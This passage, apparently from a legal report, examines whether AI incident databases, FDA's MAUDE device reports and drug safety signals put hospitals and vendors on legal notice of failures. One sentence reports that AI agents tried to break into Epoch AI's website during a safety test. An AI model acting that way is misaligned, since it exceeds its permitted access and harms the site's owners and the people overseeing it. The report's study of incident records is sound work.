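One of the weaker responses came from the developer of a sepsis prediction tool that had made far more errors in a hospital than the developer had advertised. The developer's spokesperson pointed out that customers could adjust the tool themselves. If so, a second hospital would need to know the first one's settings to tell whether the warning applied.

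Incidents involving AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves with tools such as a web browser, take even more information to explain. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) that an investigator needs activity logs, documents about the system and details of the tools it used. Public databases usually contain none of these.

The entries often contain small errors. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) checked 253 incidents involving AI agents and confirmed 168 as recorded. It confirmed another 76, nearly a third, only after a correction, usually to a number, a date or the name of the model. That brought the total confirmed to 96%. This is accurate enough for a warning, but a claimant who has to show that two accidents involved the same model would need to check the original source.

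### One entry checked against eight facts

In the Tesla case, Judge Bloom asked for eight facts about each earlier crash. An AI Incident Database entry from November 2026 is a fairly good record to compare with that list. A self-driving bus hit a stone wall in Toyooka, Japan, on the first day of a public trial. Within days, the database listed the accident as Incident 1825 and reproduced a notice from the city.

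| Fact | What the entry provides | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | An Autonomous a2z ROii bus; no software version | Partly |
| Date | 9 November 2026, 11:31 a.m. | Yes |
| Configuration | No settings, and no mention of whether a person had taken control | No |
| Task | Carrying passengers in a public trial | Yes |
| Type of failure | Swerved left to avoid an oncoming large vehicle and hit a roadside wall | Yes |
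| Suspected cause | Unknown, under investigation | No |
| Source | The city's own notice | Yes |
| Other circumstances | Six passengers, an operator and a safety officer aboard; no injuries; service suspended | Yes |

Suppose another town runs the same bus, and a month later the bus swerves away from a lorry and hits a cyclist. If the town had read the entry, the cyclist could argue that it should have called the manufacturer and kept the bus off narrow streets until someone knew what caused the Toyooka accident. The two accidents are probably similar enough to support that argument, even though nobody was hurt in Toyooka.

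The entry would not prove that the bus was defective. The oncoming driver may have been at fault, or the operator may have been steering. Without the software version, the cyclist also could not show that the second bus had the same fault, since the manufacturer might have fixed it since then. The town's lawyers would add that the notice is an early announcement, not the finding of a completed investigation, so it might not qualify for the hearsay exception for official findings. If the city later publishes a cause, that document will be much stronger evidence than the entry.

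The city at least made clear that it did not know the cause. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends that everyone who files a first report mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown. This would help courts as well as researchers, because a blank field could mean that the reporter did not know, did not ask or did not think it mattered.

### What a deployer would find

The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* page lets users search the text and details of its incidents. A hospital would naturally search for its product by name, and sometimes that works. Atherton's list includes an allegation that the TruDi surgical navigation system contributed to a patient's stroke during a sinus operation, and another entry names Westlaw's CoCounsel as the source of false quotations in a court case. But the stroke happened in May 2023 and the editors did not add it until 2026,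 so a hospital that searched before buying the system in 2025 would not have found the entry.

*Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) calls searching by tool or vendor name the "least reliable" approach. A popular general-purpose model may have dozens of incidents, most of them irrelevant to a specific use such as note-taking. A name search also misses the same failure in a competitor's product. Some entries have no useful name to search for. The AI Incident Database lists Amazon's experimental hiring tool under the generic heading *Enterprise AI systems*. The research organisation Epoch AI reported that AI agents tried to break into its website during a safety test, but it did not name the models because it had not verified which ones were involved.

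Searching by type of failure is unreliable because the labelling is incomplete. When the editors reviewed the records in 2024, only 188 of the 750 or more incidents had labels for technical cause, so filtering on those labels would have excluded about three-quarters of them. A plain text search avoids that problem but depends on the reporter's wording, since one journalist may call an added dose a hallucination while another calls it a transcription error.

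Kornilova and colleagues prefer to search by task, using a method from Trustible, a company that sells AI governance software and sponsors the database. A language model writes a short statement of what the system in each incident was meant to do, and a similar statement for each AI system a customer uses. The software then looks for pairs with similar meanings. An incident in which a coding assistant copied unlicensed code could therefore come up for a company that uses a different assistant for the same job. Kornilova and colleagues acknowledge that the generated statements may be wrong, and that finding no match does not mean there is no risk.

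Searching this way makes sense for safety but complicates the legal argument. A hospital that learns another company's note-taking tool has added doses to notes has good reason to check its own tool. If a patient later sues, the hospital will argue that the tools have different developers and perhaps different faults. Under the looser similarity test for notice, the patient may be able to answer that the warning concerned unchecked AI notes from any developer's software.

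### Whether deployers search at all

Trustible's service is evidence that at least one company sees a market for this kind of search. Kornilova and colleagues do not report how many customers use it or whether any customer has changed or dropped a system because of a match.

The best evidence on ordinary practice comes from Mengesha and colleagues, who interviewed 42 AI risk and safety professionals between January and April 2026. Interviewees across sectors said they relied on news alerts, personal contacts and occasional searches. Compliance teams at financial firms depended on links colleagues shared. Only two interviewees worked in healthcare. The researchers chose people whose jobs involve AI risk, and if even they don't search systematically, a practice manager at a small clinic almost certainly doesn't.

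Some hoped that companies and governments would pool their own incident data instead. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that this has not happened either.

Doctors and lawyers can rely on custom as a defence, because searching these databases is not yet customary in either profession. A shop cannot do so as easily after *The T.J. Hooper*, the case about tugs without radios. Its better defence is that a search would have taken hours and turned up little of use. That defence will weaken if automatic matching becomes cheap and accurate. A deployer that subscribes to a matching service will have actual notice of any alert its staff read, and will need to record how they responded.

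### Do the records make failures foreseeable?

McGregor, Paeth and Lam wrote that issues in the database "serve as notices" that an incident is likely unless deployers act. They were writing about safety, by analogy with lists of software vulnerabilities, but their point is easy to extend to negligence law, because foreseeability concerns the general kind of harm. Of the 148 entries added in one three-month period, 19 concerned fabricated or faulty material in legal documents, journalism and other formal records. A jury could accept from these entries that chatbots invent quotations, even without an error rate. A company that puts a chatbot's answers into official documents without checking them would therefore struggle to argue that such errors were unforeseeable.

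*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a newer collection, is more cautious. It tells users not to estimate the prevalence of failures from its records, rank vendors by them or draw causal conclusions about AI agents' autonomy or the controls on them. It adds that citing a record does not mean endorsing every claim in it. A defendant could reasonably object to being treated as knowing something that the record's compilers will not vouch for.

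An incident entry that gives no product version and lists the cause as unknown cannot establish that a hospital should have known its particular tool added doses. The entry is usually a summary of a news story, and the hospital had no duty to read every news story about AI. An entry may lead to stronger evidence, such as a regulator's finding or a supplier's admission, in which case the patient should rely on that document instead.

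The argument for foreseeability is stronger for broad categories of failure. Biases in the record make it useless for comparing hospitals or products, but it is still evidence that a kind of failure has happened many times in different places. As with checking citations, a deployer does not need to know the software version to see that someone should read an AI-written note before signing it. A list of news stories is a weak reason to insist on an expensive precaution, such as replacing the tool.

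A search that finds no incidents is also weak evidence for the defence. A hospital that searched for its tool and found nothing can show that it made some effort. But newspapers would report so few cases of a tool adding a dose to a patient's notes that the hospital still has no good reason to stop checking the notes.

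## What studies of medical device reports show

US law requires manufacturers and hospitals to report certain injuries involving medical devices, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes most of these reports in a database called MAUDE. Unlike most AI incident databases, MAUDE does not depend on journalists. But the reports can be late, vague or in the wrong category, and for two decades the FDA kept millions of them out of public view.

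### How MAUDE works

A manufacturer must report deaths and serious injuries that its device may have caused. It must also report a malfunction that harmed no one if a repeat would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone. The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* lists different duties for importers and for "user facilities", which include hospitals and nursing homes but not doctors' offices.

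| Who reports | Deaths | Serious injuries | Malfunctions | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | To the FDA | To the FDA | To the FDA | 30 calendar days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed |
| Importer | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Hospital or nursing home | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the manufacturer, or to the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | No duty | 10 working days |

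Doctors and patients can also report voluntarily. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting*, a hospital counts as aware of an event once its medical staff are, so its ten days to report can start before any manager hears of it.

If the hospital's AI note-taking tool counts as a medical device, which is uncertain, the hospital would have to tell the FDA and the manufacturer if the added dose killed the patient. It would not have to tell anyone if a nurse noticed the dose and did not give it. The manufacturer might have to report that near miss, but only if it found out. The most useful early warnings therefore depend on hospitals reporting them voluntarily.

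The FDA receives over two million medical device reports a year. Its *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)* states that the agency reviews all of them, but Lalani and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Reporting of Death* that death is the only category in which it routinely reviews every report. The FDA uses the reports, alongside other evidence, to look for possible safety problems, and may then warn doctors or seek a recall.

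The FDA does not verify most reports before publishing them. It also cautions that MAUDE alone is not enough to calculate how often a device fails, because many events go unreported and the database does not record how often people use each device. In *Device and Patient-Related Complications of Renal Denervation for Uncontrolled Hypertension*, Gopannagari, Achuta and colleagues (2026) found 33 reports about two new devices for treating high blood pressure. They could not calculate a complication rate because they found no reliable public count of US procedures.

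The FDA's *Device Adverse Event Overview* advises against using the reports as "the sole source of information for clinical decision making". A hospital could fairly cite that advice to explain why it kept using a device after one report, but the advice would be a poor excuse for not calling the manufacturer.

### Deaths in the wrong category

A hospital that searched MAUDE only for reports classified as deaths would miss many deaths. Lalani and colleagues used software to search reports from the end of 1991 to April 2020 for phrases such as "patient expired", and then read samples themselves. The software found 290,141 reports that suggested a death or serious injury. Reporters had classified 151,145 of these as deaths. About 23% of the other 139,000 or so, roughly 31,500 reports, also described a patient who had died. About 17% of the deaths in the sample were therefore outside the death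 category.

Some of those reports may have been classified correctly, because the FDA wants a report classified as a death only if the device may have contributed. But if the cause of death is unknown, the reporter is supposed to choose the death category. Misclassification also affects prominent products. CTSNet's *Miscategorization of Deaths* puts the share of misclassified deaths at 17.5% for the Sapien 3 heart valve and 24.7% for the MitraClip, which repairs a leaking heart valve.

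### Late reports

Everhart and colleagues (2025) compared the date on which each manufacturer said it had learned of an event with the date on which the FDA received the report. They covered 4.4 million manufacturer reports from September 2019 to December 2022. According to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, the results were:

| Time from manufacturer's knowledge to FDA receipt | Reports | Share |
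|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Dates missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

BMJ Group's headline figure of more than 1.2 million reports that missed the deadline includes undated reports as well as late ones. About 600,000 were demonstrably late, including 1,004 reports of deaths. Among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those about the highest-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9% of those about the lowest-risk devices. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports.

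Everhart's team could not determine why companies reported late or whether the delays harmed anyone. The delays still matter for notice. If a manufacturer learned of a fault in January and reported it in September, a hospital that searched MAUDE in June did nothing wrong by missing it. But the manufacturer had actual notice in January, and its own report gives that date.

### Millions of reports outside public view

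Some reports never reached MAUDE, the public database. Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon, was helping to remove an appendix in Pittsburgh when the surgical stapler locked up. He searched MAUDE for similar failures and found nothing, but more than two-thirds of the leading surgeons he surveyed had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had, according to KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*.

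FDA reviewers had been reading thousands of nearly identical reports, so in the late 1990s the agency began letting some manufacturers send periodic spreadsheets instead, under a programme called alternative summary reporting. Shuren, who headed the FDA's device centre, defended the programme in *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting* as a way to spend less time on well-known problems and more on new ones. The centre had granted 108 exemptions under the programme.

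In 2016, MAUDE received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while nearly 10,000 malfunction reports went into the hidden files. A hospital that checked MAUDE carefully would have concluded that staplers rarely failed. A biomedical engineer who regularly read the public reports for several Denver-area hospital systems told KFF Health News that he had never heard of the hidden reporting programme. Neither had a former FDA commissioner or the leading device experts at ECRI, a non-profit that advises hospitals on safety.

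The engineer's work is evidence that at least some hospitals already have someone read MAUDE, whereas AI risk professionals rarely read AI incident databases systematically. A patient could use the engineer's work to argue that checking MAUDE is a reasonable precaution for a large hospital. But the precaution has limits, because even a specialist could not find reports that the FDA had not published.

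The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released the old reports. KFF Health News counted 5.7 million of them, and ICIJ put the total at more than six million in *FDA releases vast trove of hidden medical device injury and malfunction reports*. They are still awkward to use. In *FDA Updates MDR Program in an Effort to Increase Transparency*, Lenz (2019) noted that the agency supplied them only as compressed files, each covering one year. An ordinary MAUDE search would miss most of them.

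Manufacturers of eligible devices can still group certain malfunctions into quarterly summaries, but these now appear in MAUDE and cannot include deaths or serious injuries. Under a separate exemption, makers of pelvic mesh could file one public report for a batch of lawsuits. One such report covered as many as 1,175 alleged injuries, so MAUDE can have far fewer entries than there were events.

KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm* describes a lawsuit by a woman who blamed a Covidien stapler for a leak in her bowel. She alleged that the company had hidden the risk by keeping its reports out of the public database. Covidien denied her claims and said the FDA had invited it in 2001 to report that way. Whoever is right, the company knew about the malfunctions it had reported, and her hospital had no practical way to look them up.

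### Power morcellators: twenty-two years without a report

A power morcellator has spinning blades that cut tissue into pieces small enough to remove through a tiny incision. Surgeons used it to remove the uterus or fibroids (benign growths) from at least 100,000 US women a year, according to The Cancer Letter's *GAO report* (2017). If a woman had an undetected cancer, the blades could spread it.

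The FDA allowed the first power morcellator on the market in 1991. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the FDA's handling of the devices in *Cancer Risk Led FDA to Warn Against Certain Uses of Power Morcellators* (2017). The FDA cleared 25 submissions for morcellators between 1991 and 2014, but did not begin to receive reports of the devices spreading cancer until late 2013. The FDA warned against using them for fibroids in April 2014 and announced stricter labelling that November.

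According to Drugwatch's *FDA Took 23 Years to Warn About Morcellator Cancer* (2017), the FDA had known since 1991 that a morcellator could spread cancer, but thought the risk was between 1 in 500 and 1 in 10,000. In 2014 it estimated that about 1 in 350 women having the procedure had an unsuspected uterine sarcoma, a type of cancer. The new figure was not far above the top of the old range, but much higher than most of it.

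At that rate, 100,000 operations a year would involve about 290 women with a hidden sarcoma. The FDA eventually identified 285 reports in total, according to Mesh Medical Device News Desk's *GAO Report on Power Morcellators*. Not every hidden cancer spread, but most cases probably went unreported. One reason is that the morcellator had cut up tissue as designed, and before November 2014 doctors and hospitals would not have thought to report the spread of an unsuspected cancer.

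A careful hospital that searched MAUDE in 2012 would have found no warning, so the database could not have put it on notice. The hospital's own pathology results might have done so, because laboratories examine tissue after these operations, and a hospital that performed 700 a year should have seen about two hidden sarcomas. Its doctors would still have needed to connect those results with the risk of spreading the cancer.

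From April 2014, every hospital using morcellators should have known about the cancer risk. RAPS's *FDA puts major restrictions on power morcellators* reported that some doctors argued the alternatives were ineffective or more dangerous for a few women. A hospital might reasonably have kept the device for those women, but it would have been unreasonable to keep using it without telling patients about the risk.

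### Riata: outsiders find a pattern

Riata leads, made by St. Jude Medical, are wires that connect an implanted defibrillator to the heart. Their internal cables could wear through the insulation and protrude. By February 2012 the leads had been recalled, and cardiologists were discussing the episode in NEJM's *What Are the Lessons of the Riata ICD Lead Recall?* (2012).

Robert Hauser and colleagues at the Minneapolis Heart Institute then searched MAUDE for deaths among patients with Riata leads and, for comparison, among those with Quattro Secure, a competing lead that more patients had. They attributed 22 deaths to failure of a Riata lead and five to failure of a Quattro Secure, according to NEJM's *20 Deaths Linked to New Problem with Riata Leads*.

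The comparison partly made up for the missing denominator. Hauser's team did not know the exact failure rate of either lead, but the one with fewer users had more reported deaths from failure. That would be hard to explain if the two were equally safe, unless doctors were much more likely to report Riata deaths. The recall may have made them somewhat more likely to do so.

The figures were also easy to misread. Of the 133 deaths in the search, 71 involved Riata leads, and Hauser's team attributed 22 of those 71, or 31%, to lead failure. MedCity News described this as a 31% failure rate, but the percentage doesn't measure how many Riata leads failed. In its response, now on Abbott's *RIATA Lead Communications* page, the manufacturer pointed out that the study was based on a search of reported complaints.

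Hauser's team thought the deaths came from electrical failures, not from the protruding cables that had attracted most of the attention. If so, a clinic that X-rayed a patient and saw no protruding cable could not assume the lead was sound. *Cable externalization and electrical failure of the Riata family* (Zeitler, Pokorney and colleagues, 2015) later combined clinical studies that did have denominators. It found that protruding cables significantly increased the risk of electrical failure, but that leads without them also failed.

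The recall put hospitals that had implanted Riata leads on notice of the insulation problem. No court should expect an ordinary hospital to have found the electrical problem in MAUDE by itself, since that took specialists who read accounts of deaths and chose a suitable comparison. But once the study appeared in March 2012, hospitals could learn about the electrical problem more easily. DiMarco summarised the study for other clinicians in *Riata ICD Lead Failures*. In *Crawford*, a single article in *The Lancet* was not enough to put an anaesthetist on notice, but a cardiology department whose patients had recalled leads had much more reason to read a new article about them.

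### Essure: publicity multiplies the reports

Essure was a small metal coil that doctors placed in the fallopian tubes as permanent contraception. The FDA approved it in 2002 and received fewer than 1,000 reports about it in the next eleven years. Then women who blamed the device for pain, bleeding and other injuries organised online, and the media covered their campaign. By mid-2015 the FDA had more than 5,000 reports.

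Many of the new reports came from the women themselves. *Safety reporting of Essure medical device* explains that MAUDE accepts voluntary reports from patients as well as mandatory ones from companies and hospitals. Lawsuits later added thousands more. The FDA held a public hearing in September 2015 and announced a prominent warning and a patient checklist the next year. Bayer, the manufacturer, stopped selling Essure in the United States at the end of 2018.

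This is stimulated reporting. The increase does not mean that the device became five times as dangerous, because some women were reporting symptoms that had begun years earlier. The reports could still be accurate, and the low count before 2013 may have been just as misleading, because pain and bleeding have many causes and a doctor might not have connected them with the coil.

A clinic's own patients were probably its earliest source of notice. If several women returned with similar pain after the same procedure, a careful clinic would have asked the manufacturer about it and searched MAUDE, however many reports there were nationally. For a clinic without such complaints, the hearing in September 2015 is a reasonable date for notice. By then the allegations were public and the regulator had taken them seriously enough to investigate. The clinic needed to tell new patients about the dispute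 and about other forms of contraception, even if it did not accept that Essure caused every reported injury.

### What MAUDE contains about AI devices

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, matched 823 AI-enabled devices with 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and an app-based blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports. The paper states that fewer than five devices produced over 98% of the reports, but its table shows that the four largest product categories produced about 82%. Either way, most of the devices had few reports or none.

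A product with many reports was not necessarily dangerous. Many of the reports about the glucose monitor described mistakes by users, such as inserting expired test strips, and its manufacturer may also have been unusually diligent about reporting. The only two deaths in the data involved people who had used the monitor, but neither report attributed the death to the device. A system for monitoring hospital patients remotely had only two reports, but both described a failure to send emergency alerts to the right people.

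Reports about AI devices lacked important details more often than reports about other devices. The date of the event was missing from 32%, compared with 22% for devices generally, and none said where the event happened. Location matters for AI because a model that works well on one hospital's patients may do badly on another's.

The bigger problem is that many AI failures do not look like malfunctions. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that tells each of 100 patients that they have an 80% chance of a disease, when only 30 of them have it. The device is wrong about the group, but no single patient's result proves it, because some patients with an 80% chance of a disease will be healthy. A doctor who sees one healthy patient has nothing obvious to report. Doctors may also ignore a tool they find useless without telling anyone. A hospital could detect the inflated risk estimates by comparing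 them with its own patients' outcomes, but it could not rely on MAUDE reports to reveal them.

Other researchers have had similar trouble finding AI or software failures. Ceross and Bergmann (2021), in *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device*, found only 215 reports about standalone medical software among 5.1 million reports from 2015 to 2019, but they counted only products whose official category mentioned software. Handley and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports about AI-enabled devices and judged that AI might have contributed to the problem in 108 of them. Another 148, more than a third, lacked enough information to tell.

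An injured patient who relied on one of those 148 reports would struggle to show that it warned the hospital about the AI. The report might still have warned the hospital about the device. If a scanner misses tumours, the hospital needs to check the scanner's results whether the fault lies in the AI, the camera or the operator.

### Which AI devices manufacturers recalled

In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 AI-enabled devices up to August 2024, by which time 43 had been recalled. Half of those recalls came within about 15 months of authorisation. The researchers looked for earlier signs of trouble in MAUDE and in safety notices that manufacturers issued in 18 European countries.

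| Where the device appeared | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| MAUDE and European notices | 16 | 8 (50%) |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 (28%) |
| MAUDE only | 36 | 6 (17%) |
| Neither | 826 | 22 (3%) |

A device with reports in MAUDE was much more likely to be recalled than one without any. But 29 of the 43 recalled devices had no matching report there, so a hospital that relied only on MAUDE would have had no warning about two-thirds of them. It could have found seven of those 29 in the European notices, which are free online.

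These figures may exaggerate how well the records predict recalls. Manufacturers issue the European notices to announce corrective action, which often accompanies a recall. The study also counted any report up to August 2024, so some may have arrived after the recall. With only 43 recalls, the estimates are very uncertain. Devices with European notices alone had an estimated 4.3 times the recall risk of devices with no record, with a plausible range of 1.0 to 13.1.

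The clinical evidence behind a device may be more useful to a buyer than its incident history. Manufacturers recalled 2.6% of devices with a clinical performance study and 7.8% of those without one. After adjusting for other differences, Ren and colleagues found a weaker and less certain link between missing study information and recalls. Still, a hospital can ask for a clinical study before it signs the contract, when a new product may have no incident history. The most common problems among recalled devices concerned how people used them, so the hospital should also ask whether the study involved ordinary staff or the developer's own experts.

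### Is there evidence that MAUDE reduces injuries?

Good evidence shows that reports sometimes lead to warnings and recalls. RAPS's *Study calls for proactive surveillance* describes an analysis of 93 FDA safety communications about devices. Reports from patients, health professionals or manufacturers triggered 44 of them, more than any other source. The FDA's own inspections and other assessments triggered 32.

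A warning reduces harm overall only if doctors hear about it and change what they do, and the change causes less harm than it prevents. When surgeons stopped using morcellators, some women were spared having the device spread a cancer, but women who had open surgery instead faced its risks. Counting only morcellator injuries would overstate the warning's benefit.

*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) comes closest to testing whether patients became safer. It analysed 10,624 MAUDE reports from 2000 to 2013 and divided them by the manufacturer's figures for the number of operations. Injuries and deaths stayed at about 83 per 100,000 procedures from 2007 onwards. If reports helped make robotic surgery safer, the effect was too small to appear in that rate.

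But the study was not designed to evaluate MAUDE, and its count of 1,391 injuries in fourteen years came from that incomplete database. KFF Health News later found that the robot's manufacturer had filed a single public report covering about 1,400 injuries alleged in lawsuits. Better reporting could also have hidden a real improvement in safety.

A convincing study would need injury counts from hospital records or insurance claims rather than MAUDE, the number of patients who had each procedure, and a comparison group. For example, researchers could look at what happened after the hidden reports were released in 2019, comparing the change in serious bleeding after stapler operations with the change in complications from similar devices whose reports had always been public. If only the stapler injuries fell, publication might have helped. But the FDA began reviewing staplers at about the same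 time and later tightened its oversight, so researchers would have to separate the effect of the reports from the effect of the FDA's actions.

None of the studies of MAUDE described here made such a comparison. Lalani, Everhart and Babic examined the quality of the reports, and Ren examined recalls. The claim that MAUDE has reduced injuries therefore rests on the reasonable assumption that some of the warnings worked. Shuren called active surveillance the future of device safety. This method uses software to continuously check routine medical data for signs of harm, and it would supply the denominators that MAUDE lacks.

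An injured patient has to prove that heeding a particular report or warning would have prevented her injury, not that MAUDE makes medicine safer overall. A woman whose cancer spread after a morcellator operation in June 2014 could cite the FDA's warning from two months earlier and say that she would have chosen a different operation if her surgeon had mentioned it. If she had had the operation in 2012, she would have found nothing in MAUDE to cite.

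## What studies of drug safety reports show

Researchers have traced the effects of drug reports further than those of device reports. They have studied how regulators responded, whether doctors then prescribed differently and, in a few cases, whether patients benefited. Drug reporting has had decades of funding, legal backing and expert staff, so its results are probably close to the best that a record of AI failures could achieve in its early years.

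### From a suspected reaction to a warning

Suppose a woman starts taking a new blood pressure drug and returns to her doctor with jaundice. In the United States, neither of them has to report it, but either can through the FDA's MedWatch service. If they tell the manufacturer, the company must report the case to the FDA within 15 days when the reaction is serious and not mentioned on the drug's label. British doctors and patients can use the Yellow Card scheme, and the EU keeps reports in a database called EudraVigilance.

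The American studies of reporting described here used FAERS, which for years collected the American reports. In March 2026 the FDA moved those reports to a new system, AEMS, which RAPS describes as publishing them in real time. The agency planned to add device reports in May, according to CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS*.

FDA staff regularly search the reports for safety signals, patterns that suggest a hazard without proving one, and the agency posts a list of potential signals every quarter. *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* explains that a listing means the FDA is evaluating the risk, not that the drug causes the reaction or that doctors should stop prescribing it. After the evaluation, the FDA may do nothing, ask for more data, change the label, require a plan for managing the risk, or take the drug off the market.

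A hospital pharmacist who reads the list therefore has notice of an open question. A court probably wouldn't blame the hospital just for continuing to use the drug, but might well blame it for sending a jaundiced patient home with another month's supply. The manufacturer has to act sooner than a reader of the list might expect, because federal labelling rules require it to add a warning once there is reasonable evidence of a causal link, even without proof.

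### The proportional reporting ratio

The FDA receives more than two million drug reports a year (Medical Xpress, 2022), so reviewers need help deciding which to look at first. *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) describes a simple method, developed on the Yellow Card data, that compares how often a reaction appears in reports about one drug with how often it appears in reports about other drugs.

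| | Reports of the reaction | Reports of anything else | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug in question | a = 20 | b = 180 | 200 |
| All other drugs | c = 1,000 | d = 99,000 | 100,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio, or PRR, is

PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)] = (20/200) / (1,000/100,000) = 0.10/0.01 = 10

Evans and his co-authors counted a result as a signal if there were at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. The example easily meets these criteria, with a chi-squared value of about 160.

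They then tried the method on the 15 newly marketed drugs with the most reports in Britain and got 481 signals for 1996 to 1998. About 70% were reactions doctors already knew about, and 13% probably came from the illness the drug was treating. That left 17%, or about 80 signals, to investigate. An injured patient who showed a court a list of high ratios would not have proved much until an expert had sorted them the same way.

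Both fractions count reports rather than patients, so the ratio of 10 does not mean that people who take the drug are ten times as likely to have the reaction. The 200 reports might concern a drug taken by 2,000 people or by two million. The ratio can also change when the risk stays the same. If another 200 patients report that the drug gave them headaches, the reaction makes up 20 of 400 reports and the PRR falls to 5, although the same number of people had the reaction. The EU's medicines regulator, the EMA, also uses the PRR and accurately calls a high result a "signal of disproportionate reporting".

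### What publicity and lawsuits do to the ratio

Suppose a television programme covers the reaction, and 60 more patients who have had it send in reports. The drug now has 80 such reports out of 260. As with Essure, publicity alone has raised the PRR, here from 10 to about 31.

Something similar happened in France with pergolide, a drug for Parkinson's disease. The national database had no reports linking it to heart valve damage before a safety alert and 63 afterwards, including five about damage that had occurred before the alert. Pergolide can damage heart valves, so doctors probably learned from the alert to recognise a connection they had been missing.

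Lawsuits can distort the figures more than alerts do. *FDA Officials Explain When Litigation Can Impact Drug Safety Signals* (Brennan, 2019) describes an analysis in which two FDA officials found that 65% of the 27,918 reports about metoclopramide, a stomach drug, were connected with litigation. Litigation reports about one drug can also hide a danger from another. If lawyers added 9,000 reports of the reaction in the example, all blaming one other drug, the reaction would make up 10,000 of the 109,000 reports about other drugs. The PRR for the first drug would drop to about 1.1, and the signal would disappear. The officials found that about 4% of the high ratios in their data appeared only when they left out the litigation reports.

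Most official alerts seem to have little effect on reporting. In *Stimulated Reporting*, Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues (2014) compared reporting before and after FDA alerts. For 43 drugs they could also use a sham alert, an arbitrary date five quarters before the real one. Reports rose in the two quarters after 21 of the real alerts and 25 of the sham ones, and they rose by at least half after seven of each. Four of the five researchers worked for a company that analyses FAERS data and had some interest in the data being sound, but the sham dates are a sensible control. The study did not separately test television coverage or lawsuits, so it is compatible with the metoclopramide figures.

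In a negligence case, then, the dates of the reports matter as much as the total. Twenty reports that arrived before any publicity are good evidence that the manufacturer had a reason to investigate. If another five hundred arrive after the publicity, they do not show that the danger grew. The claimant hardly needs them to prove notice, because the publicity was itself a warning to the manufacturer.

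### How many reactions go unreported

Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers searched intensively for reactions and then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94% of reactions had not been reported. In the 19 studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was still 85%.

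If 94% of reactions go unreported, 60 reports would stand for about 1,000 reactions, but the rate varies too much to multiply every count this way. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in which the national programme received reports of only 4% of 674 episodes. At one Australian centre, staff had reported about 72% of severe skin reactions. Barrow, Waller and Wise (2006), in *Comparison of hospital episodes with ‘drug‐induced’ disorders*, compared British hospital records with Yellow Cards for 20 types of reaction. The number of Yellow Cards ranged from zero to 130% of the recorded admissions, so for at least one type the hospital records were less complete than the Yellow Cards. Deaths seemed more likely than other reactions to be reported to the Yellow Card scheme.

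These studies had an independent way to find unreported cases, which nobody has for AI incidents. A drug manufacturer that has received ten reports of liver failure should assume that there have been more, and a low count is a poor reason to delay an investigation.

### What regulators did with the signals

Dhodapkar and colleagues (2022), in *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals*, followed the 603 potential signals from FAERS that the FDA posted between 2008 and 2019. By December 2021, the agency had finished evaluating 413 of them.

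| Outcome | Signals | Share of the 413 |
|---|---|---|
| No regulatory action | 91 | 22% |
| Some regulatory action | 322 | 78% |
| Change to the label | 319 | 77% |
| Public safety communication | 59 | 14% |

(Some signals led to both a label change and a communication.)

This is good evidence that reports change what regulators do. But FDA staff had already discarded the weak patterns before posting the list, so it does not follow that 78% of all suspicious patterns turn out to be real. The raw ratios in the British test were a much less selective group.

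The researchers also looked for published evidence on the 82 signals posted in 2014 and 2015. They found relevant research on 57 of the signals that the FDA had resolved, but at least one study supported the agency's decision for only 17 of those. Schneider (2022), in *Study highlights lack of transparency in FDA's regulatory safety actions*, explains that case reports did not count as support, and 70% of the publications were case reports or collections of them. The other 40 decisions may still have been right, since large studies of very rare reactions are unlikely and the FDA can see trial data and details of reports that outsiders cannot. But Joseph Ross, the study's senior author, objected that when the agency changed a label, it seldom documented any evidence beyond case reports.

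A label change is strong evidence of notice because it warns every prescriber about the risk, but it may be weak evidence that the drug caused a particular patient's illness.

Drugs have often been withdrawn on equally thin evidence. In *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) found that case reports were the best evidence available for 71% of the withdrawals. The share fell from 85% for drugs launched in the 1950s to 35% for those launched between 2000 and 2008, although the later group included only 26 drugs. Regulators and companies were evidently willing to act without statistical proof long before the US Supreme Court noted the practice in *Matrixx*.

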